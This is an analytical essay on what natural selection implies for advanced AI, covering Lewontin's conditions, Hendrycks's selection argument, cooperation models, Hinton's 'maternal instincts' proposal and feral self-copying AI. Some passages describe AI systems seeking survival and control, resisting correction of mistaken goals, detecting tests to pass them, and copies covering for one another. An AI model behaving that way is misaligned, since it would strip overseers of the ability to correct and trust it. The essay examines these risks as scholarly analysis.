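# Evolutionary analogies for advanced AI: what natural selection does and does not tell us about a designed intelligence

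## What the analogy claims and what natural selection requires

Evolutionary analogies for advanced AI are arguments that draw conclusions about artificial intelligence from the history and behaviour of living things. They all raise the question of whether the behaviour of evolved organisms is a reliable guide to the behaviour of an intelligence that people design. Some writers think it is, and expect AI systems to compete with people much as species compete with one another. Others think that a machine without ancestors has no reason to fight anyone. A third group focuses more on how evolution made organisms than on what organisms do, and treats the origin of the human mind as the closest known precedent for training an artificial one.

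The debate is hard to follow because it conflates three questions that have to be answered separately: whether AI systems are under natural selection, what selection would favour if they were, and whether an AI system needs a history of selection to do harm.

### Natural selection

Natural selection is a change in a population that happens because some heritable variants leave more copies than others, with nobody choosing the outcome. The population need not consist of animals, or even of living things. *The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970), by the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin, made this point by reducing Darwin's argument to three conditions: individuals differ, the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring resemble their parents in how well they do. While all three hold, the population will evolve. Biologists call these Lewontin's conditions,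 or variation, differences in reproduction, and inheritance. A variant's fitness is the number of copies or offspring it is expected to leave. The definition uses the expected number because the actual number also depends on chance events, such as lightning killing the best-equipped animal in a herd.

A small example shows how much a slight difference can do. Take 1,000 simple organisms that copy themselves once and die. Of these, 990 are ordinary and leave one copy each on average, while ten carry a variant that leaves 1.1. The next generation has 990 ordinary organisms and 11 of the variant, whose share has gone from 1% to about 1.1%. Nobody would notice. But the ratio of variant to ordinary organisms grows by the same factor every generation, so if $p_t$ is the variant's share after $t$ generations,

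$$\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}=\frac{1}{99}\times 1.1^{\,t}$$

The share is only 2.6% after ten generations and about 10% after twenty-five. It passes one half in generation 49, when $1.1^t$ first exceeds 99, and reaches 99% in generation 97.

Natural selection stops if any one of the conditions is missing. If all 1,000 organisms are alike, no variant can become more common. If the ten made extra copies because they were in a sunny spot, and their offspring scatter at random, the advantage is not passed on.

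The conditions also don't specify how traits are inherited, and Lewontin allowed for culture as well as genes. Nor do they require scarcity. In his example, two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, and the strain that divides faster takes over the population without taking anything from the slower one. Selection can therefore happen without the combat that the word tends to suggest.

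A variant's fitness also depends on its environment. Lewontin described test-tube experiments by Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues, who let molecules of RNA (a chemical relative of DNA) multiply in a mixture that contained a copying enzyme. One mutant resisted a chemical that interferes with the copying. With the chemical present, the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original type every 4.1. Starting from equal numbers, there would be more than a thousand mutants for each original after 41 minutes. Without the chemical, both types doubled every minute, so the mutant had no advantage. Anyone who claims that selection will favour some trait in AI systems therefore has to specify the environment.

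Lewontin's criteria have one more gap, and much of the argument about AI depends on it. As the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine*, the criteria do not specify why some variants reproduce more than others. The reason may be a drought, or a pigeon breeder who prefers certain tails. The breeder's pigeons meet all three conditions and evolve, but this is not natural selection because a person chooses which birds breed.

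### Selfishness without malice

In the evolutionary sense, a trait is selfish if it helps its bearer propagate at others' expense, with or without intention. The fast bacteria in the broth do not qualify, because their growth does not harm the other strain. Tumours and some chromosomes do, though neither has intentions. Lewontin described chromosome variants in fruit flies that get into more than their fair share of sperm or eggs, even though females with two copies of some of these variants reproduce less well. He also cited cancer, in which a line of cells escapes the normal check on division and crowds out its neighbours.

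Writers on AI risk have adopted this usage. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) counts an AI as selfish if it automates a task and leaves many people jobless, and adds that such a system may not even be aware of what a human is. It also counts an AI as selfish if it helps people build more intelligent successors that people understand less well, since that reduces human control. The usage is consistent but very broad. A power loom that put weavers out of work would be selfish by the same standard. Showing that AI systems will be selfish in this sense is therefore not enough to show that they will be dangerous, let alone hostile.

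### How developers make an AI model

The AI model behind a current chatbot is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which determine how the program turns an input into an output. Developers start with arbitrary values. They feed the program a huge quantity of text, have it predict each next fragment, and measure how far off it was. A method called gradient descent then adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and the cycle repeats until the model can continue almost any text plausibly. Developers then train the model on feedback and tasks. It answers questions or attempts tasks that can be checked, such as writing a program that has to pass tests. People, other models or automatic checks score the attempts, and further adjustments make high-scoring behaviour more likely. When the developer is satisfied, it fixes the parameters and copies them onto as many machines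 as its customers need.

Natural selection has no obvious place in the development of an AI model. Training usually changes a single model, with no population of rivals leaving different numbers of offspring. The copying happens afterwards, and the copies are identical, so there is no variation among them to select. If selection acts on AI systems, it has to act mostly at a larger scale, through companies' choices about which models to keep, build on and imitate, and customers' choices about which to buy.

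### Three arguments

That larger scale is where the argument from selection begins:

1. AI systems vary, later systems inherit features from earlier ones, and some spread more widely than others.
2. Wherever this is so, selection takes place.
3. Selection tends to favour selfish variants.
4. Therefore AI systems will tend to become selfish, at people's expense.

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks made the best-known case for it in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). On his account, AI systems vary in their algorithms, data and computing resources. They inherit traits when developers adapt an old system or when one AI learns from another, and the systems that spread are the more accurate, cheap or self-preserving ones. Premise 3 needs its own defence because, as the bacteria in the broth show, it does not follow from the other two. Hendrycks does not say that everything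 that evolves is a threat. Car designs and political parties both evolve, but car designs are not agents and parties cannot exist without people. The argument therefore also requires AI systems that act for themselves, can manage without humans and compete with them, and a system can meet Lewontin's conditions without having any of these traits.

The argument from absent ancestry goes the other way:

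1. Animals fight, dominate and hoard because ancestors that did so left more offspring.
2. AI systems have no such ancestors, since people design them.
3. Therefore AI systems will lack these drives unless somebody builds them in.

The psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Yann LeCun have both defended versions of the argument that an AI need not share human vices such as a hunger for dominance, because it is designed rather than evolved. *The Selfish Machine* grants that alien life might well share these vices, since it would almost certainly trace back to natural selection somewhere. An AI built in a laboratory seems to be different. *Motivations for Artificial Intelligence, for Deep Learning, for ALife* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. It holds that the AI systems developed so far are tools with no motivations of their own, so blame for the risks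 may fall entirely on the people who use them.

However, the conclusion follows only if selection is the sole source of such behaviour. A room without a fire can still be warm because the sun is shining in. Similarly, an AI might seize control of something merely because control helps with the task it was given.

Then there is the argument from human evolution:

1. Natural selection optimised our ancestors for one result, leaving copies of their genes.
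2. People nevertheless want all sorts of other things. They will pay for sweeteners that contain almost no energy.
3. Training likewise optimises an AI system for a result, by adjusting whatever inside the system produces it.
4. Therefore a trained AI may end up pursuing something other than what its developers trained it for.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect advanced AI to cause human extinction unless its development stops, rely heavily on this version of the analogy. It compares natural selection to gradient descent, as two optimising processes. It does not require that AI systems be under selection, so a reader who rejects the argument from selection entirely can still accept it.

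The argument from selection and the argument from absent ancestry reach conflicting conclusions, but both depend on the premise that selection makes creatures nasty. If selection also makes creatures kind, both arguments are weaker, because selfishness follows less easily from selection and a machine without ancestors may lack affection and fairness as well as aggression.

### What an argument by analogy needs

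In an argument by analogy, we expect an outcome known in one case to occur in another. The argument works if both cases share the feature that causes the outcome. Sharks and submarines both move through water, which resists blunt shapes, so a shark's outline is a fair guide to a submarine's. A shark's gills are no guide to a submarine's design, because they serve an animal that has to draw its oxygen from the water. Similarities and differences that don't affect the outcome are irrelevant, however many there are. For example, the difference between wet brains and dry computers matters only if wetness helps cause the outcome.

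The argument from selection applies to AI only if a system's own traits get it copied, those traits benefit it at others' expense, and nobody intervenes. The argument from human evolution perhaps requires that training, like natural selection, rewards behaviour regardless of what the system wants. Critics can reply that the mismatch between what selection rewarded and what humans want came from something peculiar to genes, or to a world that changed faster than genes could follow, in which case less of it carries over to training. The argument from absent ancestry requires the most, because it infers that an outcome will be absent from the absence of one cause, which follows only if every other cause is absent too.

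### From Butler to artificial life

People began to compare machines with evolved life within four years of *On the Origin of Species*. In June 1863 The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the young English writer Samuel Butler, signed "Cellarius". It contains much of the present debate. Butler wrote that usefulness to man had played the part among machines that natural selection plays among animals and plants. In his example, small watches had descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day drive clocks to extinction. He expected machines to succeed humans as the supreme beings on earth and to be nicer than humans: "No evil passions, no jealousy, no avarice". He also thought machines would treat people as well as people treat horses and dogs, because machines would depend on people to feed, repair and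 reproduce them. Yet he called for the immediate destruction of every machine. It is hard to tell how seriously he meant any of this.

Butler also kept changing his mind. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, Taylor and Dorin's 2018 history of such ideas, traces his views from a letter of 1865, in which machines are extensions of the human body, to the novel *Erewhon* (1872), in which they live like parasites on their makers' appetite for material gain. It also describes a more precise statement from a talk of about 1867 by Alfred Marshall, later a famous economist. Marshall imagined a machine that makes others like itself, with slight accidental variations, so that those best at supplying themselves with fuel run longest. These conditions are very nearly the ones Lewontin listed about a century later. In 1929, the physicist J. D. Bernal thought the issue would hardly arise, since people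 would use artificial life for their own purposes and let it evolve freely only in experiments.

By the end of the 1980s, some programs could already copy themselves. Farmer and Belin (1991), in *Artificial Life*, predicted that within fifty to a hundred years people would create a new class of organisms, which would then reproduce and evolve into something else. Their main example was the computer virus, which copies itself and uses its host's energy. They conceded that viruses of the day evolved mainly through human programmers, because random changes to the code nearly always broke it. They expected "Lamarckian" evolution next, named after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who believed that a giraffe that stretched its neck would have longer-necked young. Something like this could really happen in artificial life, because a designer, at first human and later perhaps the organism itself,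 could see what would be useful and write it directly into the next generation. Farmer and Belin thought this would make evolution extremely fast and might bring competition with humans. They also noted that people would shape the innate drives of what they made, at least at first. Deliberate revision for commercial ends describes how companies now develop AI models much better than random mutation does.

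Farmer and Belin wrote of "organisms" and "species" without much hesitation, but this vocabulary has critics. In *Darwin in the machine* (2025), Selin Nugen surveys its use in evolutionary computing, artificial life and writing on existential risk. She argues that it encourages people to imagine AI systems as separate, autonomous individuals, and sometimes as a non-human species under the same pressures as animals, while overlooking the wider scholarship on evolution. She asks researchers to think harder about where the comparison stops applying, and to work with other disciplines against the misinformation it can spread.

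She objects mainly to the effect of such language on an audience. Her objection would not refute the argument from selection, which does not need the word "species". RNA in a test tube evolves, though it is not a species in any ordinary sense. But she does point to a real difficulty. Applying Lewontin's conditions requires counting copies, and with AI it is unclear what to count: a file of parameters, each running instance of it, or the whole lineage, meaning a system together with the copies and successors derived from it. The word "species" makes that choice sound settled. It also suggests a body to protect and an urge to survive, which Lewontin's conditions do not mention.

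## How natural selection produces cooperators

Natural selection often produces creatures that help one another. Worker ants raise the queen's offspring and usually leave none of their own. Almost every cell in a human body dies without passing anything on to the next generation. Biologists can state fairly exactly when selection favours help like this, so we can ask whether AI systems would meet the same conditions with one another or with people.

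### Why costly help is a puzzle

Suppose that an act of help costs the helper $c$ and gives someone else $b$, both in units of fitness, and that $b$ is larger than $c$. Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, considers a population of $N$ individuals who meet at random. If $i$ of them help whomever they meet and the rest never help, the average gains of a helper and a non-helper are

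$$f_C=\frac{b(i-1)}{N-1}-c \qquad\qquad f_D=\frac{b\,i}{N-1}$$

Suppose a group of $N=100$ animals includes 50 helpers, and each act of help takes $c=1$ from the helper and gives $b=3$ to another animal. Helpers gain 0.48 each on average and non-helpers 1.52. The gap is $c+b/(N-1)$ whatever the mix, so helpers dwindle until none are left. Everybody ends up worse off, because 100 helpers would gain 2 each and 100 non-helpers gain nothing.

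Every solution changes either who receives the help or what the helper gets back. *Social semantics* (West, Griffin and Gardner, 2007) sorts the solutions by where the gain in fitness comes from. Helping brings a direct fitness benefit when it increases the helper's own reproduction, and an indirect one when it increases the reproduction of others who carry the same genes. Biologists also speak of direct and indirect reciprocity, which differ in who repays the help, but both bring direct fitness benefits.

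### Help for relatives

The biologist W. D. Hamilton published the best-known solution in 1964. A gene that makes an animal help its sibling can spread because the sibling may carry the same gene. Biologists call this kin selection, and Hamilton's rule gives the condition for it:

$$rb>c$$

Here $r$ is relatedness, the probability that the recipient shares the gene through common descent. It is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for cousins. If helping lowers the helper's fitness by 1 and raises the recipient's by 3, a gene for helping siblings loses 1 and gains 1.5 on average, so it spreads. A gene for helping cousins gains only 0.375, so it dies out. It would spread only if helping raised a cousin's fitness by more than 8.

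Animals can help their relatives without recognising them. If the young settle close to where they were born, an animal that helps all its neighbours will mostly help relatives. West and colleagues also describe a rarer possibility, the "greenbeard", in which a gene makes its carriers help and gives them a visible mark, so that they can favour one another even if they are unrelated.

Biologists still argue about the rule. Birch and Okasha (2015), in *Kin Selection and Its Critics*, attribute part of the disagreement to the rule having several versions. One is always true, another assumes that selection is weak, and a third needs further restrictive assumptions. Anyone who applies the rule to machines therefore has to specify what the costs and benefits are and how they affect copying, as Lo and Zhao attempt in their analogue for AI.

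Kin selection between AI systems would require heritable differences in how readily they help. The help would have to go mostly to systems with the same tendency and change how many copies of them get made. Kin selection cannot operate between AI systems and people. A language model learns from human writing and may sound like us, but when it helps someone have more children, those children do not carry the model's tendency to help. Relatedness is therefore zero, so kin selection would not favor that help however much the person benefits.

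### Help that the recipient repays

Unrelated animals help each other too. Robert Trivers argued in 1971 that selection can favour such help if the recipient later returns it, which is called direct reciprocity. The standard model is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players decide each round whether to help each other. In any single round, a player does better by refusing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both help than if both refuse.

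The political scientist Robert Axelrod held two computer tournaments to find a good way to play. People sent in 14 programs for the first and 62 for the second, and the programs played one another. Tit-for-tat won both. It helps in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. It can never beat the partner it is playing, because it refuses to help only after the partner has refused. It won because it did well with many different partners.

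Whether tit-for-tat can survive under selection depends on $w$, the probability that two players will meet again. If $w$ is 0.5, a pair meets twice on average. Two tit-for-tat players then gain 4 each, while a player who always refuses gets 3 out of a tit-for-tat partner in the first round and nothing afterwards. If $w$ is 0.2, the pair meets only 1.25 times on average, two tit-for-tat players gain 2.5 each, and refusing pays better. The threshold is

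$$w>\frac{c}{b}$$

or one third in this example. This shows only that tit-for-tat can hold its ground once it is common. A single tit-for-tat player among refusers loses 1 with every new partner and gets nothing back. Even if pairs meet ten times on average, tit-for-tat starts to spread only when it makes up more than one in eighteen of the population. Axelrod and Hamilton, who took the tournament results into biology in 1981, suggested that a cluster of relatives could get it started.

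Mistakes also cause trouble, because after one accidental refusal two tit-for-tat players take turns retaliating. Nowak describes a more generous version that still helps with probability $1-c/b$ after a refusal. Here that is two times in three, which soon ends the retaliation.

For AI systems to reciprocate, each has to recognise the other when they meet again, remember how it behaved, and be able to withhold help. A chatbot that starts every conversation from scratch can't do this. For selection to produce reciprocity, the gains from it must also affect which systems get copied. But a system that plans ahead could reciprocate without a history of selection, because it expects help in return. Helping would benefit the system under the same inequality, with $b$ and $c$ now measured by whatever it is trying to achieve.

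Reciprocity between AI systems and people has a different weakness, because it requires each side to have something to give that helps the recipient more than giving it hurts the giver. People now supply AI systems with electricity, chips and money. Samuel Butler relied on this kind of dependence when he predicted that machines would treat people well. An AI that could obtain all of these without people would lose nothing by refusing to help them.

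### Help that others repay

People also help strangers they will never meet again. Nowak and Sigmund (2005), in *Evolution of indirect reciprocity*, sum up one explanation as "I help you and somebody else helps me". Third parties repay the helper because they know the helper's reputation.

Suppose that helpers turn away anyone they know to be a refuser, and that they know a refuser's record with probability $q$. A helper who meets another helper gains 2, as before. A refuser who meets a helper gains 3 if the helper doesn't know its record and nothing otherwise, so it gains $3(1-q)$ on average. That average is 1.5 when $q$ is 0.5, which is less than a helper's 2, but it rises to 2.4 when $q$ is 0.2. In general, helping does better than refusing when $q>c/b$, which is Nowak's condition.

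Reputation depends on a rule for judging people as well as on gossip. If refusing to help always earns a bad name, then someone who refuses to help a cheat gets one too. *Stern-Judging* (Pacheco, Santos and Chalub, 2006) describes a model in which selection led to a simple rule that avoids this problem. Under this rule, people earn a good reputation by helping the good or refusing to help the bad, and a bad reputation by helping the bad or refusing to help the good.

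Reputation can encourage cooperation among AI systems only if their identities last. A million copies of one model might share a single reputation, so one copy's cheating would harm them all, and each would have a strong reason to behave. But a system that could restart under another name would leave its record behind. When people judge an AI, $q$ depends on how much they find out. Reputation gives an AI less reason to cooperate if it does most of its work unobserved or if few people understand that work.

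### Neighbours and groups

The original puzzle assumed that individuals meet at random. If they deal only with a few neighbours, helpers can form clusters and mostly help one another. Nowak reports that selection can favour helping when $b/c>k$, where $b$ is the fitness the recipient gains, $c$ is the fitness the helper loses, and $k$ is the average number of neighbours. With four neighbours each, the recipient must gain more than four times what the helper loses.

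Separate groups can have a similar effect. Refusers outbreed helpers inside any mixed group, but groups of helpers grow faster and split in two more often, and in Nowak's model each split drives another group extinct. If selection is weak and splits are rare, helping can evolve when

$$\frac{b}{c}>1+\frac{n}{m}$$

where $n$ is the maximum size of a group and $m$ is the number of groups. Twenty groups of up to ten members need a benefit of only 1.5 times the cost. Ten groups of up to fifty need 6 times. Nowak treats neighbourhoods and groups as mechanisms separate from kin selection. West and colleagues put at least some of the spatial models under kin selection, since neighbours that stay where they were born tend to share genes.

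Software has no natural neighbourhood, because anyone can copy it to a distant machine in seconds and it can exchange messages with any system on the network. Clusters of helpful AI systems would therefore need somebody to build and maintain them. Companies might count as groups, but they would be few and large. If ten companies each ran up to 10,000 agents that spread within the company as animals do in the model, help would have to benefit the recipient 1,001 times as much as it set back the helper. Selection might also act on mixed teams of people and AI systems. It could then favour AI systems that help their human teammates, but not people on rival teams.

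### Punishment

Suppose helping reduces an individual's fitness by 1, while refusing brings an even chance of a punishment that reduces it by 3. Refusers then lose 1.5 on average and would do better to help. But punishing usually reduces the punisher's fitness too. An individual who helps but leaves the punishing to others avoids that loss, so punishment needs explaining just as helping did. For this reason Nowak does not count punishment as a separate mechanism. He notes that evolutionary models of punishment all rest on reputation, groups or networks. West and colleagues list punishment and policing alongside reciprocity, as ways of enforcing cooperation that bring direct fitness benefits. The two views are compatible, since punishment can make helping advantageous while another mechanism makes punishing advantageous.

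For an AI system under selection, a penalty is anything that reduces the number of its copies or successors. Developers can already delete a system, retrain it or withdraw it from sale, and they have commercial reasons to do so if customers avoid products that misbehave. These penalties work only while people can detect misbehaviour and still have the power to respond. AI systems could also police one another, but they would need a reason to report an offender instead of joining in.

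### Copies of the same model

Copies of one AI model seem to fit Hamilton's rule perfectly. Their parameters are identical, which suggests setting $r=1$, and the rule then favours helping whenever the recipient gains more than the helper loses. The cells of a human body have $r$ close to 1, and they cooperate closely.

However, Hamilton's rule explains a trait by past selection. Siblings help each other because, over many generations, genes for helping siblings left more copies than rival genes did. An AI model need not have gone through any such selection, since developers usually copy it only after training it. We can use the relatedness of 1 between copies to predict what selection among lineages of copied models might favour in future, but not to explain why two copies cooperate today.

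West and colleagues count a behaviour as cooperation only if selection favoured it at least partly because it benefits the recipient. Elephant dung feeds beetles, but elephants did not evolve to produce it for that reason, so producing it is not cooperation. The help that one copy gives another may likewise be a by-product.

Shared training, rather than natural selection, could explain why copies of an AI model cooperate. A model trained to answer requests helpfully will probably do so when the request comes from its copy. Two copies may also pursue the same result because training gave them the same aims, and each can predict that the other will make the same decision in the same situation. Developers can also train several copies together and score the team. Gradient descent then strengthens whatever raises the team's score, and every copy receives the same adjustment. This can produce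 very thorough cooperation without any copy reproducing more than another.

Copies of an AI model with identical parameters can still have conflicting aims, for example when one is instructed to bargain for a buyer and another for the seller.

Kin selection should make an AI system favour its copies over equally useful strangers, and close variants over distant ones, whereas general training in helpfulness should produce no such preference. But even a clear preference for copies would not establish kin selection, because a model could learn it from human writing about family loyalty. Cooperation among AI agents is evidence of kin selection only if variants differed in how they treated their copies and the helpful variants spread for that reason.

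Such a history could arise if, for example, a company ran thousands of teams of agents, kept the most successful and built the next generation from them. That would be domestication, in which people control which systems get copied and by what criterion, and the company could change the criterion if it disliked the results. If AI systems copied themselves without human control, natural selection could favour loyalty among copies, and Hamilton's rule gives no reason to expect that loyalty to extend to people. Such loyalty might be worse for us than selfishness, since selfish copies would have less reason to cover for one another.

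### Hinton's maternal instincts

Most of these mechanisms would give a far more capable AI little reason to cooperate with people who can neither repay nor punish it. Geoffrey Hinton, who received the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has proposed maternal instincts as another basis for its goodwill. He told a conference in August 2025 that people should stop trying to dominate AI and instead be like babies in the care of an AI mother (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models with ‘maternal instincts’*).

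Hinton expects capable AI agents to quickly acquire the goals of staying alive and getting more control. He thinks they will be too clever for people to keep submissive. Harrison Dupré, in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, quotes him as saying that a mother controlled by her baby is the only model we have of a more intelligent thing controlled by a less intelligent one. Hinton added that most AI mothers would not want to lose their maternal instinct, because they would not want us to die.

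Parental care evolved because mothers that fed and protected their young left more surviving offspring, who inherited whatever had made their mothers attentive. By West and colleagues' definitions, this care has a direct fitness benefit because the young are the mother's own offspring. Selection also acted on babies, since those whose cries brought help were more likely to live. The same history explains why being weak and less intelligent is not enough to receive a mother's care. A cat looks after her kittens but eats mice, although baby mice are just as helpless. Many animals abandon or kill some of their own young when food is short.

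People are not an AI's offspring, and their survival does not spread its traits. A designer would therefore have to build in everything that selection gave mothers, and more. The AI would need to care about all of humanity, including people whose interests conflict, even when this went against its own interests. In a later talk in Toronto, Hinton said that AI systems should care more about us than about themselves, according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it’s our mother*.

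The designer would also have to decide what counts as good for people. A crying baby can get its mother out of bed, but it doesn't decide where the family lives or what's for dinner. Babies grow up and make such decisions for themselves, whereas people might always be less capable than the AI. Adults could reasonably object to an AI that protected them but made these decisions for them, even if it loved them.

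Harrison Dupré objects that the maternal instinct may not exist in the form Hinton needs. Many women do not bond with their babies at once, and research suggests that the bond often develops over time. This is a stronger objection to the word "instinct" than to the proposal, because if mothers partly learn to care, an AI might learn it too. But selection had already shaped mothers' brains to learn this, and a designer would have to find a substitute for that shaping as well.

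Hinton's argument about stability is more persuasive. In October 2026 he argued that an AI able to rewrite its own code should still not want to remove its concern for people, according to ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026). A mother may long to sleve while her baby cries, but she would not want to lose the instinct that keeps her from doing so, because losing it would harm the baby. This seems right, but the argument applies to any terminal goal, meaning anything an agent pursues for its own sake. An AI with a slightly mistaken idea of human welfare would have the same reason to resist correction.

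Finding the mistake in time could be difficult. In the same talk Hinton warned of a "Volkswagen effect", named after the carmaker that cheated on emissions tests, in which an AI notices that it is being tested and changes its behaviour to pass. This problem did not arise with natural selection, which acted on whether the young survived and not on how caring the mother seemed. The magazine Entrepreneur reported in 2025 that Hinton did not know how to build such an AI, and in Toronto he called the idea "the best I can do here, so far".

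### When cooperators become one individual

Cooperation sometimes goes so far that the partners become parts of a new individual, which biologists call a major transition. Separate genes joined to form chromosomes, single cells formed bodies, and some insects formed colonies. The complex cells of animals and plants began when one microbe came to live inside another. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) distinguishes fraternal transitions, in which relatives join, from egalitarian ones, in which the partners are unrelated. In both, the new whole must itself meet Lewontin's conditions.

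An experiment that Rainey reports shows how selection on groups can override selection on their members. One strain of bacteria glowed red and another glowed green, and the green strain grew faster. The experimenters grew mixtures of the two in 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they discarded half the wells and used each of the other 30 to start two new ones. When they chose the surviving wells at random, the green strain had taken over every well after 35 rounds, but when they kept the wells closest to an even mixture, both strains survived. The experimenters chose which wells reproduced, but Rainey argues that a natural environment can also make groups reproduce as units, until the groups evolve ways to do so themselves.

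In September 2025 Rainey and Michael Hochberg suggested that humans and AI might undergo such a transition. The opening of their article, reprinted in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (Bownds, 2025), describes an AI system that spreads through a society's institutions, advises people, learns from them and shapes them in turn, but does not reproduce. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) calls the idea speculative. In the possible future it describes, people would provide reproduction and energy, and AI would serve as the centre for information. It lists early signs, including AI's influence on people's choice of partners and their growing reliance on AI for memory and decisions.

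Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, states that reliance is not enough and that humans and AI would have to reproduce together, as a unit. An AI that does not reproduce fails this test because it changes the conditions under which people evolve but creates no lineage of human–AI pairs. Rainey sees two ways to meet the test. AI systems might form their own lineages and enter partnerships with people, which would need policing, sanctions or a choice of partners to keep the two sides' interests aligned. Alternatively, a society might ensure that every child receives an AI derived from the ones their parents used.

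Inheritance looks like the weak point in the second route. A child who received a copy of her parents' assistant would probably replace it within a few years, long before she had children, so they would inherit little of it. Human evolution is also slow. At 25 years a generation, a variant with the 10% advantage from the earlier example would need more than 1,200 years to become the majority.

Companies could evolve much faster. Rainey suggests that if a company's routines and knowledge were stored in a portable AI system, somebody could copy the system to a new site and recruit staff around it. The new company would then resemble its parent, and competition could favour the combinations of people and AI that left the most descendants. Schönfeldt also considers replicating organisations in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence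 Organisations*, because it is unclear how people and self-copying AI lineages could otherwise enter a transition in individuality.

It is hard to say how people would fare. Hochberg, quoted by the Max Planck Institute, says the change would not necessarily be threatening, since in many of life's great transitions the parts lost some autonomy but the result was more complex and stable organisation. Rainey's 2026 article is less reassuring. He argues that people could end up in a position similar to that of the mitochondrion, and that having created the AI would not protect them. The mitochondrion was once one of the two microbes that formed the complex cell. It now supplies the cell with energy, has lost most of its genes and is controlled by the nucleus.

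## How natural selection produces predators, parasites and arms races

Natural selection favours harming others, just as it favours helping them, when doing so leaves more copies of whatever caused the behaviour. Organisms harm one another in four main ways: predation, as when a lynx kills and eats a hare; parasitism, as when a tapeworm lives in a dog's gut and takes part of its food; aggression between rivals, as when two stags fight over a group of females; and taking a resource that others need, as when a beech tree shades the seedlings below it.

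Only the stags show anything like hostility. A cat arches its back and hisses at a rival, but it stalks a mouse in silence because it wants a meal and isn't hostile to the mouse. The seedlings die even though the beech can't be hostile to anything.

People who argue about the dangers of AI often have different kinds of harm in mind. Films about war between machines and humans depict aggression between rivals. Pinker and LeCun address this fear when they say that a designed machine need not seek dominance. An AI that spread by running on other people's computers without permission would resemble a parasite. Predation has hardly any counterpart, since a computer gains little from a human body. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels fear competition for resources, like that between a tree and the seedlings it shades. TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving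 AI is like an invasive species* reports their argument that AI systems and people already share energy and computing power, so an AI that copied itself efficiently would eventually divert resources vital to human survival. Such an AI could do this without malice, so proving that AI lacks hostile drives would not answer this fear.

### Predators that depend on their prey

A predator that eats only one kind of prey can't prosper for long once that prey is scarce. In the 1920s Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra independently expressed this in a pair of equations, where $N$ is the number of prey and $P$ the number of predators:

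$$\frac{dN}{dt}=rN-aNP \qquad\qquad \frac{dP}{dt}=baNP-mP$$

Without predators, prey multiply at rate $r$. Each predator catches prey at rate $aN$, where $N$ is the number of prey. Each catch adds $b$ new predators, and predators die at rate $m$.

Suppose that hares multiply at a rate of 1 a year ($r=1$), each lynx catches hares at a rate of 2% of the population a year ($a=0.02$), every 20 hares caught produce one new lynx ($b=1/20$), and lynxes die at a rate of 0.5 a year ($m=0.5$). The hares increase only while there are fewer than $r/a=50$ lynxes, and the lynxes increase only while there are more than $m/(ba)=500$ hares. If there are 80 lynxes, the number of hares falls. By the time 100 hares remain, lynx deaths outnumber births five to one. Lynx numbers fall until the hares can recover, and the cycle begins again.

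The equations allow a hare population to fall below one animal and then recover, which is impossible in reality. In the 1930s the biologist Georgy Gause put single-celled predators into test tubes with their prey. The predators ate all the prey and then starved. A predator that depends on its prey will suffer when the prey runs short, but it may still wipe the prey out.

### When the victims die out

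Boudry takes comfort from the balance between predators and prey. Suppose some AI systems went feral, copying themselves and competing without human control. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, expects that people would find them very hard to stamp out but that the world would not end, because parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction and predators rarely kill all their prey. He adds another precedent in a later essay: viruses often evolve to become less lethal, according to Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*

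He is right about most of the species we can observe. But a predator that drove its only prey extinct also died out, so the surviving predator-prey pairs are a biased sample.

The balance also depends on the predator having nothing else to eat. If the lynxes can live on squirrels too, and squirrels support lynx births at rate $g$, their equation becomes

$$\frac{dP}{dt}=P\,(baN+g-m)$$

With $g=0.6$, lynx births exceed deaths even when there are no hares. Once the lynxes number more than 50, the hares decline towards zero and the lynxes survive. Something similar happened on Guam, where the brown tree snake arrived by accident around the end of the Second World War. It wiped out most of the island's native forest birds and survived by eating lizards.

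Parasites with several hosts can be just as destructive. A skin fungus has apparently wiped out dozens of amphibian species in recent decades, partly because other amphibians carry it without dying. Selection can favor milder viruses when mildness helps them spread, but not for their hosts' sake. Australia released the myxoma virus in 1950 to control rabbits, and it killed nearly every rabbit it infected, often before it could spread far. Somewhat milder strains replaced it because they had longer to spread, but these still killed most ordinary rabbits.

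Habitat loss offers even less reassurance. Suppose a marsh can support $K$ frogs, so that their numbers follow

$$\frac{dN}{dt}=rN\left(1-\frac{N}{K}\right)$$

When a farmer drains the marsh, the frogs' carrying capacity, $K$, falls to zero and they die out. The farmer's income doesn't depend on the number of frogs, so the draining doesn't slow as they become rare. By contrast, a lynx that ate only hares would go hungry as hares became rare.

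Humans have exterminated species by hunting as well as by clearing land. Hunters killed the last known Steller's sea cows within about thirty years of the animal's discovery in 1741, even though they had other things to eat. Boudry concedes in a footnote that our ancestors drove several large animals to extinction in the late Pleistocene. He treats this as an exception, a contest between a uniquely intelligent species with technology and some large, dumb animals. But people who worry about AI have a uniquely intelligent newcomer in mind, so this exception is more relevant to their concern than the usual pattern is.

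Boudry also says that feral AIs would have to compete with benign, domesticated AIs, whereas the mammoths had no such defenders. This is a better answer, but it is a forecast about technology rather than a lesson from ecology. It assumes that the AIs defending us will be about as capable as the feral ones and will stay loyal.

### Humans and gorillas

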